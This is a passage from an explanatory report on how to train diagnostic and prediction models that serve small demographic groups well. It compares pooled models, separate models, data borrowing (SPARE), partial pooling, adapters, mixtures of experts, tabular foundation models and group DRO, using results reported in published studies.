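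In *Decoupled Classifiers for Group-Fair and Efficient Machine Learning*, the published version of the same work, Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2018) tested this on datasets from OpenML. They started with 47 datasets that had at most 20 features and reported results for 45. They treated every task as linear regression, and for classification tasks they labeled the most common class 1 and all others 0. Each dataset had two groups of at least 100 examples, and they cut larger groups down to 10,000. They compared their method with a group-blind regression and a coupled one.

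With $\theta$ fixed at 0, the coupled regression significantly outperformed the separate ones on a number of datasets, as one would expect with thin data, because it has far fewer weights to estimate. Allowing other values of $\theta$ significantly improved the separate models on a number of datasets. Overall, the method with borrowing improved performance on many datasets and made it worse much less often. Dwork and colleagues present these results as scatter plots, without counting the datasets on which each method did better or giving an average gain.

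Most of the groups in this experiment were not demographic. Dwork and colleagues used the first suitable yes-or-no feature as the "sensitive" attribute, as Wang and colleagues did later. These features included "top-left-square", "white king row" and "click", and sex appears only twice. Several datasets also look like versions of one another, since "buying" and "parents" each appear twice and "click" three times. The experiment provides good evidence that borrowing data from other groups can help separate linear models when a group has little data, but little evidence of how often groups defined by race or sex would benefit.

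Cross-validation also suffers from thin data. In a group of 100, each of five test folds contains 20 people, or 16 if the developer first sets aside an outer fold, as Dwork and colleagues did. One additional mistake in a fold raises its measured error rate by five or six percentage points. The developer may therefore pick a poor $\theta$ by chance, though the hospital example suggests that a moderately wrong value often does little harm.

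### Predicting whether other groups' data will help

Another approach is to estimate in advance how much each kind of data is worth. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model a group's error as

$$\text{error}_k \approx \sigma_k^2\, n_k^{-p_k} + \tau_k^2\, n^{-q_k} + u_k .$$

The first term shrinks only when data from group $k$ is added, the second shrinks when data from any group is added, and $u_k$ is the error that remains however much data there is. The curve was fitted to results from models trained on many subsets with different values of $n_k$ and $n$. If $\tau_k$ is close to zero, other groups' data are of little use to group $k$.

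Whether other groups' data helps can differ between groups in the same dataset. In a set of skin lesion photographs, images of older patients helped the model detect cancer in patients under 55, but images of younger patients had little effect on its performance for patients 55 and over. A developer might therefore train the younger group's model on both groups' images and the older group's model mainly on its own. With book reviews, online course records and census data, a group's own data and other groups' data both mattered, and the total amount of data had the larger influence in the fitted curves.

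Rolf and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact parameter values, because quite different values can fit the same results. They also tried using the curves to plan data collection, starting from a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews for each of two book genres. Across ten pilot samples, the recommended share of one genre in a new set of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost zero to 82%. Curves for a group with only a few hundred records would be even less reliable.

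For neural networks, the distance between groups in the internal representation can help predict, with less work, how much the mix of training data will affect accuracy. Alloula and colleagues measured this distance in two large chest X-ray models, each trained on over a million images. Imaging attributes, such as the angle of view, separated the images most, followed by age, ethnicity and gender. As expected from this ordering, balancing the fine-tuning data by gender or race had little effect on accuracy, while balancing it by view or procedure raised accuracy by two to three percentage points.

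X-rays from other groups would therefore probably be good training data for most demographic groups, but the best $\theta$ would then be close to 1 and every group's model would be nearly the same as the pooled one. Borrowing data is worthwhile only if the groups are similar enough for the extra data to help but different enough for the pooled model to be wrong. Alloula and colleagues note that small samples also make groups look more different than they are, and their smallest group had only 60 images. Their groups were also broad, and a result for white and non-white patients may not hold for each ethnic group among the non-white patients.

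### A weight for each example

A single $\theta$ treats all out-of-group examples alike, although some resemble the target group much more than others do. Xu and colleagues' method for skin disease diagnosis, called SPARE, gives each image its own weight. It starts with two networks: a diagnostic model trained on the target group's images and a group predictor, which estimates from an image which group the patient belongs to. It then follows these steps for every image $x$:

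1. Find the smallest change to the image that would change the diagnosis. The size of this change is $d_c$. A small $d_c$ means that the image lies near the boundary between two diagnoses, where an extra example is most likely to refine the model.
2. Find the smallest change that would make the group predictor assign the image to the target group. The size of this change is $d_g$, and it is zero if the predictor already assigns the image to that group.
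3. Combine the two distances and convert the result into a weight between 0 and 1:

$$d(x) = \alpha\, d_c + (1-\alpha)\, d_g, \qquad w(x) = e^{-d(x)} .$$

4. Train the group's final model on all images with these weights.

Distances in a deep network have no formula, so SPARE searches step by step for the smallest change, using a technique that security researchers developed to fool image classifiers. With the default $\alpha$ of 0.5, an image with $d_c = 0.2$ gets a weight of $e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90$ if the predictor assigns it to the target group, and $e^{-0.6} \approx 0.55$ if $d_g = 1$.

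Most in-group images received weights above 0.8. For skin tone, out-of-group images received lower weights the further their skin type was from the target group's. The pattern for age was less regular. The model for older patients gave people aged 16 to 30 about as much weight as those aged 31 to 45, perhaps because skin's appearance changes little between those ages.

Xu and colleagues motivate SPARE with an error bound, but the bound supports only part of the formula. Each out-of-group image increases the bound by its weight times the model's loss on that image. This is a reason to prefer images that resemble the target group, but also a reason to avoid difficult images, which tend to lie near the diagnostic boundary. SPARE favors difficult images, so only experiments can justify that half of the formula.

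They tested SPARE on the two skin image datasets they had used to compare pooled and separate networks, Fitzpatrick-17k (light and dark skin) and ISIC 2019 (younger and older patients). The table shows F1 scores for ResNet-18 with the full method and with simpler ways of weighting the images.

| Weighting | Light skin | Dark skin | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pooled model) | 0.449 | 0.490 | 0.743 | 0.758 |
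| One fixed weight per group | 0.457 | 0.495 | 0.762 | 0.772 |
| Weight by rank of $d(x)$ | 0.457 | 0.492 | 0.754 | 0.764 |
| Keep or drop each image | 0.476 | 0.512 | 0.764 | 0.775 |
| Diagnostic boundary only | 0.466 | 0.495 | 0.752 | 0.766 |
| Similarity to the group only | 0.473 | 0.508 | 0.765 | 0.780 |
| SPARE | 0.488 | 0.517 | 0.780 | 0.796 |

SPARE improved on the pooled model by 0.027 to 0.039 with ResNet-18 and by 0.016 to 0.047 with VGG-11, whereas Xu and colleagues' separate networks had stayed within 0.008 of it. SPARE's advantage over the strongest of seven alternative methods in each test was smaller, between 0.014 and 0.032. One of the alternatives, APPLE, also learns how much each group should borrow from the others, but at the level of whole groups. Each score comes from three runs, and Xu and colleagues do not report how much the runs varied.

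The table's second row, with one weight per group, is closest to Dwork and colleagues' method. It achieved a third to a half of SPARE's gain for the two age groups but only about a fifth for the two skin tones. Xu and colleagues do not say how they chose the weight, so a carefully tuned $\theta$ might do better. Dropping the least useful images came closer to the full method, especially for dark skin (0.512 against 0.517), and developers may prefer it because it is simpler.

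Similarity to the target group alone accounted for roughly 60% or more of the gain in every group. Adding the distance to the diagnostic boundary raised the score by a further 0.009 to 0.016. Most of this further gain disappeared in every group when Xu and colleagues replaced that distance with the gap between the network's scores for competing diagnoses, a measure of difficulty that takes less computation.

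### When borrowing brings in the wrong pattern

SPARE weights an image based on whether it looks as if it came from the target group, not on whether the same diagnosis would be right for that group. In the example with opposite labels, the two groups have identical features, so a group predictor could do no better than guess. Many majority examples would get a $d_g$ of zero and nearly full weight, and the minority's model would learn the majority's rule, which is wrong for every member of the minority. A less extreme case could arise in skin diagnosis if a certain kind of spot were usually harmless in younger patients but often cancerous in older ones. The younger patients' images would look suitable for training the older patients' model and would cause it to underestimate the risk of cancer.

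Choosing $\theta$ by cross-validation offers some protection because the test uses the target group's own labels. If out-of-group data make predictions worse for the group, a lower weight will score better, provided the group has enough held-out examples to show the difference. A developer could add the same safeguard to SPARE by multiplying all out-of-group weights by a common factor and testing several values of that factor, including zero, on the target group.

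Borrowing only the examples on which the groups agree may also help. Dwork and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize photographs of people in suits, using 462 pictures of men in suits, 44 of women in suits and 1,295 of people without suits. Their separate classifiers each used only one sex's suit pictures but shared all the pictures without suits. Among the ten women ranked most likely to be wearing a suit by the classifier shared by both sexes, two wore outfits more typical of the men's pictures, a tuxedo and a blazer. The women's own classifier replaced these two with other women. Giving the shared classifier each person's sex as an input did not change its top ten. Both approaches were 94.5% accurate overall, and Dwork and colleagues offer the result only as an anecdote.

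SPARE's performance on very small groups is also unknown. Its weights depend on a diagnostic model trained on in-group images and on a predictor of group membership, and both would be unreliable with a few dozen images. Xu and colleagues expect the method to extend beyond two groups with minor changes, but each extra group needs another model trained on the whole dataset, and the group predictor would have to tell all the groups apart.

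## Sharing most parameters and separating a few

SPARE gives each group its own weighting of the data, but it still trains and stores a complete network for every group. A developer can instead train most of the network once, on everyone's examples, and keep only a small set of separate parameters for each group. This saves storage and reduces the number of parameters that must be estimated from each group's own data.

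In joint training, each image passes through the shared parameters and those of its own group, and both are adjusted to reduce the error. A group of 200 people therefore has little influence on the shared parameters, but its images almost entirely determine the group's own parameters.

### From a single threshold to a whole network

The designs differ greatly in how much they add per group. The table gives the number of group-specific parameters for ResNet-18 with eight diagnoses.

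| What each group has of its own | Per group | 40 groups |
|---|---|---|
| An offset for each diagnosis | 8 | 320 |
| Output layer | 4,104 | 164,000 |
| Scales and shifts in the normalization layers | 9,600 | 384,000 |
| Low-rank adapters (rank 4) | 34,000 | 1.4 million |
| Second half of the layers | 10.5 million | 420 million |
| Whole network | 11.2 million | 447 million |

Offsets require the fewest resources. The developer trains a pooled model on everybody, leaves it unchanged, and uses examples from each group to choose how far to raise or lower that group's scores. For a yes-or-no decision, this amounts to setting one threshold per group. Patients within a group keep the same ranking.

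Giving each group its own output layer also allows the weights on the network's 512 final features to differ between groups for each diagnosis. All groups still share the same features.

Normalization layers throughout the network rescale the signals in each channel (the network's response to one kind of visual pattern) to a standard mean and spread, then multiply by a learned scale and add a learned shift. Giving each group its own scales and shifts lets the network strengthen or weaken a pattern for that group at every depth, but not add a new pattern.

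The second half of ResNet-18's layers holds about 94% of its parameters because the later layers are much wider than the early ones. Sharing the first half therefore saves only 27 million of the 447 million parameters that 40 full copies need.

Even an output layer can be too large for a small group. It has 513 weights per diagnosis, and by the earlier linear regression formula, estimating that many weights from 1,000 in-group records gives an excess error of about half the noise variance.

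Xu and colleagues included several of these designs among the methods they compared with SPARE. Two datasets, two networks and two groups per dataset give eight comparisons with an ordinary pooled network:

| Design | F1 higher | F1 lower | Average change | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own output layers | 5 | 1 | +0.003 | −0.001 to +0.010 |
| Multitask learning | 6 | 2 | +0.003 | −0.019 to +0.017 |
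| Own normalization settings | 0 | 8 | −0.013 | −0.024 to −0.004 |
| Separate networks | 6 | 2 | +0.002 | −0.004 to +0.008 |

Separate output layers did as well as separate networks while using a tiny fraction of the parameters, although neither gained much. FairAdaBN, the normalization method, lost accuracy, but the loss may come from its added penalty on differences between groups rather than from the normalization itself. It did narrow the gap in error rates in all four combinations of dataset and network.

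### Partial pooling

A penalty can also keep a small group from straying too far from everyone else. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared parameters (not the data weight $\theta$ used earlier) and let $v_k$ be group $k$'s departure from them:

$$\theta_k = \theta_0 + v_k .$$

Training minimizes the total loss on all examples plus $\lambda\sum_k \lVert v_k\rVert^2$. A very large $\lambda$ forces every $v_k$ to zero and gives a pooled model, while $\lambda = 0$ gives separate models. Statisticians call the range in between partial pooling.

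The simplest case has one parameter per group, such as the share of patients who have a disease. Suppose that groups' true rates scatter around the overall rate $\theta_0$ with standard deviation $\tau$, and that individual outcomes vary with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $\bar y_k$ is the rate observed among a group's $n_k$ patients, the best $v_k$ minimizes

$$\frac{n_k(\bar y_k-\theta_0-v_k)^2}{\sigma^2}+\frac{v_k^2}{\tau^2}.$$

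Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$v_k=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n_k}\,(\bar y_k-\theta_0).$$

The fraction is the shrinkage weight, the part of the observed difference that the model keeps. In this example, $\sigma = 0.5$, the spread of a yes-or-no outcome that occurs half the time, and $\tau = 0.05$. The last three columns of the table show each estimate's typical error in percentage points.

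| In-group records | Shrinkage weight | Separate | Pooled | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 400 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 2.2 |

If a group's observed rate is 10 points above the overall rate, the model's estimate is 2 points above the overall rate for a group of 25, 5 for a group of 100 and 8 for a group of 400. The penalty has the same effect as adding $\sigma^2/\tau^2 = 100$ imaginary patients with the overall rate to each group. Partial pooling is therefore similar to giving out-of-group data a reduced weight, and both help most when separate and pooled estimates are equally good.

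Having many groups makes $\tau$ easier to estimate. The variance of the observed rates across groups of equal size is about $\tau^2+\sigma^2/n_k$, so a developer can estimate $\tau^2$ by subtracting the second term. With 40 groups of 100 patients, the estimate is 0.0025 with a standard error of about 0.0011. With two groups, the standard error is several times $\tau^2$. If the developer instead chooses $\lambda$ by cross-validation, test cases from all 40 groups inform a single choice, whereas choosing a separate data weight for each group would rely on that group's few test cases.

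Shrinkage reduces error on average across groups, but it can increase error for a small group that is very unusual. If a group of 25 people has a true rate 20 points above the overall rate, partial pooling will on average put its estimate only 4 points above the overall rate, an error of 16 points. A separate estimate would typically be off by 10 points.

### Additive effects for intersectional groups

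The hospital's 40 groups come from two sexes, five ethnic categories and four age bands. Instead of 40 unrelated offsets, a model can add one offset for each attribute:

$$v_k = v_{\text{sex}}+v_{\text{ethnicity}}+v_{\text{age}} .$$

Giving each sex, ethnic category and age band its own offset takes 2 + 5 + 4 = 11 offsets. If 10,000 patients were spread evenly, each of the 40 combined groups would have 250 patients, while each ethnic category would have 2,000, each age band 2,500 and each sex 5,000. Adding region of birth, with five values, would raise the number of groups to 200 but the number of offsets only to 16. Larger parts of a model can be separated in the same way. For ResNet-18, 11 output layers would need about 45,000 parameters, compared with 164,000 for one layer per group.

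An additive model misses any effect that depends on a combination of attributes. Suppose a disease is 10 percentage points more common than average among older women and younger men, and 10 points less common among older men and younger women. If the four groups are equally large, women as a whole have the average rate, and so do men, older people and younger people. Every offset is therefore zero, and the model's estimated rate is off by 10 points in each of the four groups.

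The remedy is to add offsets for combinations of attributes and penalize them. Pairs add 10 + 8 + 20 = 38 offsets and triples add 40, bringing the total to 89, one for each of the overlapping groups counted earlier. When a combination has little data, the penalty keeps its offset near zero and the estimate stays close to the additive one, but the offset can grow if data are plentiful and the combination really differs.

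### Multitask learning on census data

Multitask learning trains models for several related tasks together. Oneto, Donini and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Advantage of Multitask Learning for Fair Classification*, treat each group as a task and train linear classifiers that minimize

$$\gamma L(w_0)+\frac{1-\gamma}{K}\sum_k L_k(w_k)+\rho\Big[\lambda\lVert w_0\rVert^2+\frac{1-\lambda}{K}\sum_k\lVert w_k-w_0\rVert^2\Big].$$

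$L_k$ is the average loss in group $k$, and $L$ is the average of the groups' losses. The first term trains a shared set of weights $w_0$, the second trains each group's own weights $w_k$, and the last pulls the two together. Because $L_k$ is an average, the loss for a group of 100 people pulls $w_k$ away from $w_0$ as strongly as the loss for a group of 20,000, whereas the shrinkage weight rises with group size.

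The task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, using a census dataset with 32,561 training examples. The table shows accuracy for some of the groups. Each block divides the population differently.

| Group | Share of data | Pooled | Separate | Multitask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 66.9% | 85.4% | 78.8% | 92.8% |
| Women | 33.2% | 81.2% | 74.2% | 91.0% |
| White | 85.5% | 86.7% | 89.7% | 93.2% |
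| Black | 9.6% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 92.8% |
| Native American | 1.0% | 82.1% | 48.5% | 92.0% |
| Women of "other" race | 0.3% | 81.1% | 43.3% | 92.1% |

The rows for race match what thin data would produce. Separate models help the largest group, make no difference to the next largest and fail for the smallest, while multitask learning works for all of them.

The census results are much better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size, which is hard to believe. An accuracy of 43% on a yes-or-no question is worse than always giving the group's more common answer, so those separate models must have been poorly fitted. The men's model had about 21,800 training examples, so thin data can't explain why it scored nearly seven points below the pooled model. Xu and colleagues found an average gain of only 0.003 in F1 from the same general method with neural networks.

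Group thresholds alone gave the pooled model a moderate gain. With separate thresholds for men and women, the average of the two groups' accuracies rose from 80.2% to 83.3% on the census data and from 76.1% to 79.3% on data about reoffending.

Oneto and colleagues also tried using a random forest to guess each person's group from their other features, then selecting the weights by that guess instead of the recorded group. Two people with the same other features therefore always get the same prediction. With fairness constraints applied, this lowered average accuracy on the census data by about one percentage point and reduced the remaining gap in true positive rates. The method doesn't require a person's race at prediction time, but it still infers race and uses it, so a regulator might not consider it an improvement.

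### Low-rank adapters

Developers often adapt a large pretrained network by adding a small correction to each of its matrices, which hold most of its parameters. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the correction to an $m\times n$ matrix is a product $UV$, where $U$ has $r$ columns and $V$ has $r$ rows. For a 768 by 768 matrix and $r = 12$, the correction takes 18,432 numbers instead of 589,824. Giving each of 40 groups its own correction would still take about 737,000 numbers per adapted matrix.

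Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *FairFedMed*, share most of the correction as well. Their method, FairLoRA, uses

$$W = W_0 + U S_k V,$$

with $U$ and $V$ common to all groups and a set of $r$ strengths, $S_k$, for each group. A patient's image updates $U$, $V$ and the strengths of that patient's group only. Half of the strengths start at the same values for everyone, and the other half start with a different one strongest in each group. Forty groups need just 480 group-specific numbers per matrix at $r = 12$. In exchange, a group can only strengthen or weaken 12 shared adjustments and has none of its own.

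Li and colleagues tested FairLoRA on detecting glaucoma, an eye disease, in 16,681 patients divided among three simulated hospitals. It had a higher overall AUC than the alternatives. But at two of the hospitals its AUC was lower for Black patients (0.73 and 0.71) than for White patients (0.81 and 0.79), even though it has separate parameters for each group. In the same experiment, FedHEAL, a method with no parameters specific to demographic groups, scored between 0.76 and 0.80 for Black patients and around 0.70 for White patients.

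FairLoRA handles one attribute at a time. Li and colleagues suggest giving each attribute its own strengths, an additive design, but leave this for later work. *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters* (2026) does something similar in a recommendation system. It attaches low-rank modules for sensitive attributes to a shared language model, and a gate between 0 and 1 sets how strongly each module acts for a given user. *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* (2025) instead trains a single adapter for everyone, with a penalty on the largest accuracy gap between groups.

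### Offsets computed from a patient's attributes

The number of adapters stops growing with $K$ if a second network computes them. In HyperAdapt, which Xu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Conditioned Adaptive Offsets for Reliable Diagnosis across Subgroups*, developed after working on SPARE, the diagnostic network is pretrained and stays frozen. A small network converts the patient's attributes into a list of numbers, and further small networks turn that list into two narrow matrices, $A$ and $B$, for each layer. In an image network, the product $M = AB$ rescales the connections between channels:

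$$\text{new weight} = \text{old weight}\times(1+M_{ij}).$$

An $M_{ij}$ of 0.1 strengthens the connection between channels $i$ and $j$ by 10%. Age can enter as a number, so a 64-year-old and a 66-year-old get nearly the same network even if a group boundary lies at 65. A new ethnic category needs one more table entry. The small networks can learn interactions between attributes, but they also produce offsets for combinations that never occurred in training, and these offsets are not guaranteed to be good.

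Restricting the offsets turned out to matter for accuracy as well as size. These are the results on Fitzpatrick-17k with ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18:

| Design | Added parameters | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled network | none | 0.522 | 0.502 |
| Unrestricted offsets | 184 million | 0.518 | 0.492 |
| Rescaled channels | 4 million | 0.546 | 0.515 |
| Rescaled channels, low rank | 3.1 million | 0.557 | 0.532 |
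| The same, with layers sharing matrix $A$ | 2.5 million | 0.563 | 0.538 |

The last design uses rank 4. Raising the rank to 16 required 9.9 million parameters and lowered accuracy to 0.520, slightly below the pooled network. Adapting only the final layer gave an accuracy of 0.553, achieving about three quarters of the full gain, so it is a good first attempt for a developer with limited resources.

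Separate networks had an F1 of 0.507 on this dataset. The difference was larger on PAD-UFES-20, which has only 2,298 skin images: HyperAdapt scored 0.644, separate networks 0.595 and the pooled network 0.596. But HyperAdapt also received up to 26 facts about each patient there, including whether the lesion hurt or bled, so its advantage comes partly from this extra information. Two methods that feed such facts into a shared network scored 0.598 and 0.594, which suggests that how the network uses the facts also mattered.

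### FairMoE: one expert per group in every layer

A mixture of experts contains several alternative versions of a layer, called experts, and a router that chooses among them for each input. Xu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Rather Than Eliminating*, use this design to build FairMoE, a skin disease classifier whose experts correspond to demographic groups. It works as follows:

1. Replace every convolutional layer, the kind that detects visual patterns, with one expert per group. Each expert has the same dimensions as the original layer.
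2. Add a small router to each layer. For an image $x$, it computes a score $s_k(x)$ for how well the image fits group $k$.
3. During training, reward each router for sending different groups to different experts. The reward is the mutual information between an image's group and its expert. Let $p_{ij}$ be the share of all images that come from group $i$ and go to expert $E_j$, let $g_i$ be the share that come from group $i$, and let $e_j$ be the share that go to $E_j$. The mutual information is then

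$$\sum_{i,j} p_{ij}\,\log\frac{p_{ij}}{g_i\,e_j}.$$

4. Choose an expert at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores and on the number of examples $N_k$ in each group:

$$P(E_k\mid x)=\frac{s_k(x)/N_k}{\sum_j s_j(x)/N_j}.$$

5. Pass the image through the chosen expert and repeat the choice at the next layer.

With two equal groups, the mutual information is zero if the router sends half of each group to each expert. It is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) if every image goes to its own group's expert, and 0.19 if 80% do. FairMoE subtracts 0.01 times this quantity from the loss at each layer, so training somewhat favors specialization, but the router can still send images to another group's expert.

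The random choice lets experts learn from other groups' images, especially those near the boundary between groups. An image of intermediate skin tone may go through the light-skin expert in one layer and the dark-skin expert in the next. The router works from the image, so a doctor does not have to enter the patient's group.

Dividing by the group size $N_k$ sends more images to the small group's expert. Fitzpatrick-17k has about twice as many images of light skin as of dark, so an image that scores 0.6 for light and 0.4 for dark goes to the dark-skin expert 57% of the time. With very unequal groups, the correction could become excessive. If a group made up 1% of the data, an image with a score of 0.05 for that group would go to its expert 84% of the time. Majority images could then outnumber the small group's images in the expert meant to specialize in that group.

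The table compares F1 scores. The results for dark and light skin use ResNet-18 and those for age use VGG-11.

| Group | Pooled | Own output layers | FairMoE | SPARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark skin | 0.490 | 0.492 | 0.522 | 0.517 |
| Light skin | 0.449 | 0.459 | 0.486 | 0.488 |
| Younger | 0.687 | 0.689 | 0.725 | 0.724 |
| Older | 0.766 | 0.766 | 0.788 | 0.789 |

The results of FairMoE and SPARE never differ by more than 0.005. FairMoE chooses experts for each image, while SPARE trains complete networks and weights each image for them, but both let a group learn selectively from other groups' data. This selective learning may explain most of their gain, since separate networks without it gained almost nothing.

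A reviewer of the FairMoE paper raised another possibility, that the network improved simply because it was larger. The experiments don't compare it with an ordinary network or mixture of experts of the same size. The reviewer also noted that the ISIC collections contain many duplicate images, which can inflate results if copies of one image fall in both the training and test sets.

FairMoE is still hard to scale to many groups. Forty experts in every layer of ResNet-18 would need about 447 million parameters, the same as 40 separate networks. Xu and colleagues told the reviewers that the resources needed for training depend mainly on the number of experts, although only one expert per layer runs at prediction time. They tested two groups and proposed merging intersectional groups that have similar diagnostic needs. Adding experts to the later layers improved results more than adding them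 to the early ones, which suggests that placing experts only in the later layers could save resources.

### A common pool of experts

The number of experts does not have to match the number of groups. *Distribution-aware Fairness Learning in Medical Image Segmentation From A Control-Theoretic Perspective* (2025) gives each group its own router, but all the routers share one pool of experts. For each image, the router for the patient's group picks the few highest-scoring experts and combines their outputs in a weighted sum. Each expert learns from every image routed to it, whatever the patient's group.

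Only the number of routers grows with $K$. A simple router that scores eight experts from 512 features needs 4,096 weights, so 40 routers would need about 164,000 per layer, about as many as 40 output layers. If two groups have similar needs, their routers can select the same experts, so nobody has to decide beforehand which groups to merge.

*DuetMoE* (Tian, Park and colleagues, 2026) extends this design by letting a patient's clinical records influence the choice of experts. Across its experiments, most of which involved outlining structures in medical scans, the average gap between institutions was up to 30.7% smaller than with the best earlier model. No experiment had more than four groups, and the smallest group had 11 patients in the test set, which is too few to show how well a router learns for a rare group.

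### How many layers to share

Xu and colleagues compared four levels of sharing directly, using ResNet-18 and the two skin datasets. The figures are F1 scores.

| Sharing | Light skin | Dark skin | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 0.449 | 0.490 | 0.743 | 0.758 |
| All but the last layer | 0.473 | 0.494 | 0.756 | 0.774 |
| About half the layers | 0.479 | 0.517 | 0.771 | 0.785 |
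| None | 0.488 | 0.517 | 0.780 | 0.796 |

Scores rose as the groups shared fewer layers. Separating only the last layer achieved 62% of the total gain for light skin but 15% for dark skin, with the age groups in between. Sharing half the layers achieved 71% to 77% of the gain for three of the groups and all of it for dark skin. However, the dark-skin precision, recall and F1 for half sharing match those for no sharing to three decimals. Different networks averaged over three runs would rarely match so closely, so this may be a copying error.

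The table's top row is identical to the ordinary pooled network, which Xu and colleagues trained without SPARE's weights. The bottom row is identical to full SPARE, with both weights and separate networks. Because the rows differ in both weighting and separation, the apparent improvement in diagnosis can't be attributed to separation alone.

The unweighted baselines help to distinguish them. In these four groups, separate networks without weights improved on the pooled network by only 0.002 to 0.006, compared with 0.027 to 0.039 for the bottom row, so most of the gain must depend on the weights. Output layers without weights scored 0.459, 0.492, 0.752 and 0.758, so here too weighting accounts for much of the improvement in two groups, light skin and older patients.

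Weighting of this kind still requires some separation, because a fully shared network cannot be trained with two different sets of image weights at once. How much separation it requires is unknown. A fairer test would give the pooled network a compromise, such as each image's average weight across the groups, and then add group-specific layers one stage at a time.

Sharing early layers saves more computation than storage. Each stage of ResNet-18 takes about the same amount of arithmetic, so if every image trains all 40 groups' models, sharing the first half cuts the work from 40 passes to about 20. Xu and colleagues tested only two groups in each dataset, where the same sharing would cut the work from 2 passes to 1.5. With many small groups, it would probably be best to share more layers than in their table, since each group would have fewer images to train its own layers.

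### A group's data as context

For tables of patient records, a developer may not need any group-specific parameters. A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on a huge number of datasets, many or all of them artificial. One such model, TabPFN, learned from millions of artificial prediction tasks, according to *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (2026). The developer gives it labeled records, called the context, and a new patient's features. The model then predicts the outcome in one pass, without changing its parameters.

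A separate model for a group then becomes a separate table of examples. With 20 features and 10,000 patients, the contexts for all 40 groups would take up about 800 kilobytes. The hospital doesn't have to train anything, and it updates a group's model by adding or removing records. The computation happens at prediction instead, when the network has to process the context. The hospital must also keep patients' records available to the network.

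Pretraining could help with thin data because a pretrained model has already learned which relations between features and outcomes are common. In *Accelerometry-Derived Digital Biomarkers for Cardiometabolic Risk* (2026), the pretrained model TabPFN predicted three health measures for a sample of 1,381 people more accurately than a penalized linear model and XGBoost. The margins were modest and came from a single split of the data.

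A small context is still a small sample. *TabCUQ* (2026) distinguishes two sources of error: predictions vary with the records in the context, and a limited context can also bias them. A developer could therefore add other groups' records, but this raises the borrowing problem again. *VIP-COP* (2026) optimizes the choice of records and features on held-out data, and the same approach could select a context for each group.

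A mixed context can still leave a small group with very few records. The version of TabPFN described in *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) accepts at most 10,000 records. If the hospital chose 10,000 of its 20,000 at random, a group of 30 would keep about 15. The paper tests balancing the groups in the context as a remedy.

Good average accuracy does not ensure fair results either. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) compared models on 120 tasks built from US census surveys. Recent versions of TabPFN and TabICL were the two most accurate models but among the least fair. Fairness here meant that groups had similar rates of positive predictions, or similar rates of true and false positives. Kenfack and colleagues pretrained a model to ignore whichever attribute the user marks as sensitive, which improved these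 measures by 32% to 75% and reduced accuracy by 2% to 11%. Ignoring the attribute is the opposite of specializing for each group, and it would be a poor choice where the attribute is medically informative.

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) measures accuracy in the worst-off group. Across three datasets, TabPFN was right 79.6% of the time on average but only 66.8% of the time in that group. Training a small number of parameters to do well on the hardest groups raised accuracy in the worst-off group to 77.2% in the better of two versions, and average accuracy stayed almost the same at 79.9%.

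## Training one model with an accuracy guarantee for every group

A developer can focus training on the hardest groups, as in the TabPFN experiment, with almost any model that learns by reducing a loss. But the developer first has to decide what "doing well for every group" means. The goal of worst-group training is the single model $h$ with the smallest possible error in the worst-off group:

$$\min_{h}\,\max_k\, L_k(h).$$

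The goal of multi-group learning is a predictor $f$ that does nearly as well in every group as the best model for that group:

$$L_k(f)\;\le\;\min_h L_k(h)+\varepsilon\quad\text{for every group } k.$$

Suppose the best models for two groups err on 5% and 30% of cases, respectively, and the best compromise model errs on 32% of cases in each group. Worst-group training would select the compromise, although it gives the first group 27 percentage points more error than necessary. Multi-group learning with $\varepsilon=0.03$ would have to keep the two groups' errors below 8% and 33%.

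### Worst-group training

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), the method of *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), trains one model while shifting attention toward whichever group currently has the highest loss. Every group starts with the same weight $q_k=1/K$, and each training step has three parts:

1. Compute the model's average loss $\ell_k$ on some examples from each group.
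2. Multiply each $q_k$ by $e^{\eta\ell_k}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce the weighted loss $\sum_k q_k\ell_k$.

With $\eta=0.1$ and losses of 0.2 and 0.8, two equal weights become 0.485 and 0.515 after one step. If the losses stayed the same for 50 steps, the worse-off group would have 95% of the weight. Normally its loss falls before then, and the weight shifts to another group. Training requires knowing each person's group, but the finished model can make predictions without it.

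A large neural network can fit every training example, so all the losses approach zero and the group weights no longer matter, even though the network still does badly on new cases from the small groups. A strong penalty on large parameters, or stopping training early, keeps the training losses informative. With these measures, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points in the paper's tests on two image tasks and a language task.

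In one of the image tasks, most waterbirds appear over water and most land birds over land. An ordinary network learns to classify by the background and fails on the few waterbirds shown over land. Classifying by the bird itself works for all the pictures, and group DRO makes the network more likely to learn to do that.

Worst-group training has been much less successful on patient data. In both Pfohl and colleagues' hospital comparison and *MEDFAIR*, it was among the alternatives that mostly failed to beat ordinary pooled training. Pooled medical models may rely less on shortcuts of the waterbird kind, which would help explain these results. Reweighting the groups also cannot supply a missing blood test or make one linear rule fit two groups that need opposite rules. The improvement in TabPFN shows that worst-group training can still help with tables of personal data, at least when the starting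 model performs much worse for one group than average.

### When a fairness goal rewards making a group worse

A developer who wants equal error rates might penalize the gap between groups directly. For two groups with error rates $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, Dwork and colleagues consider the joint loss

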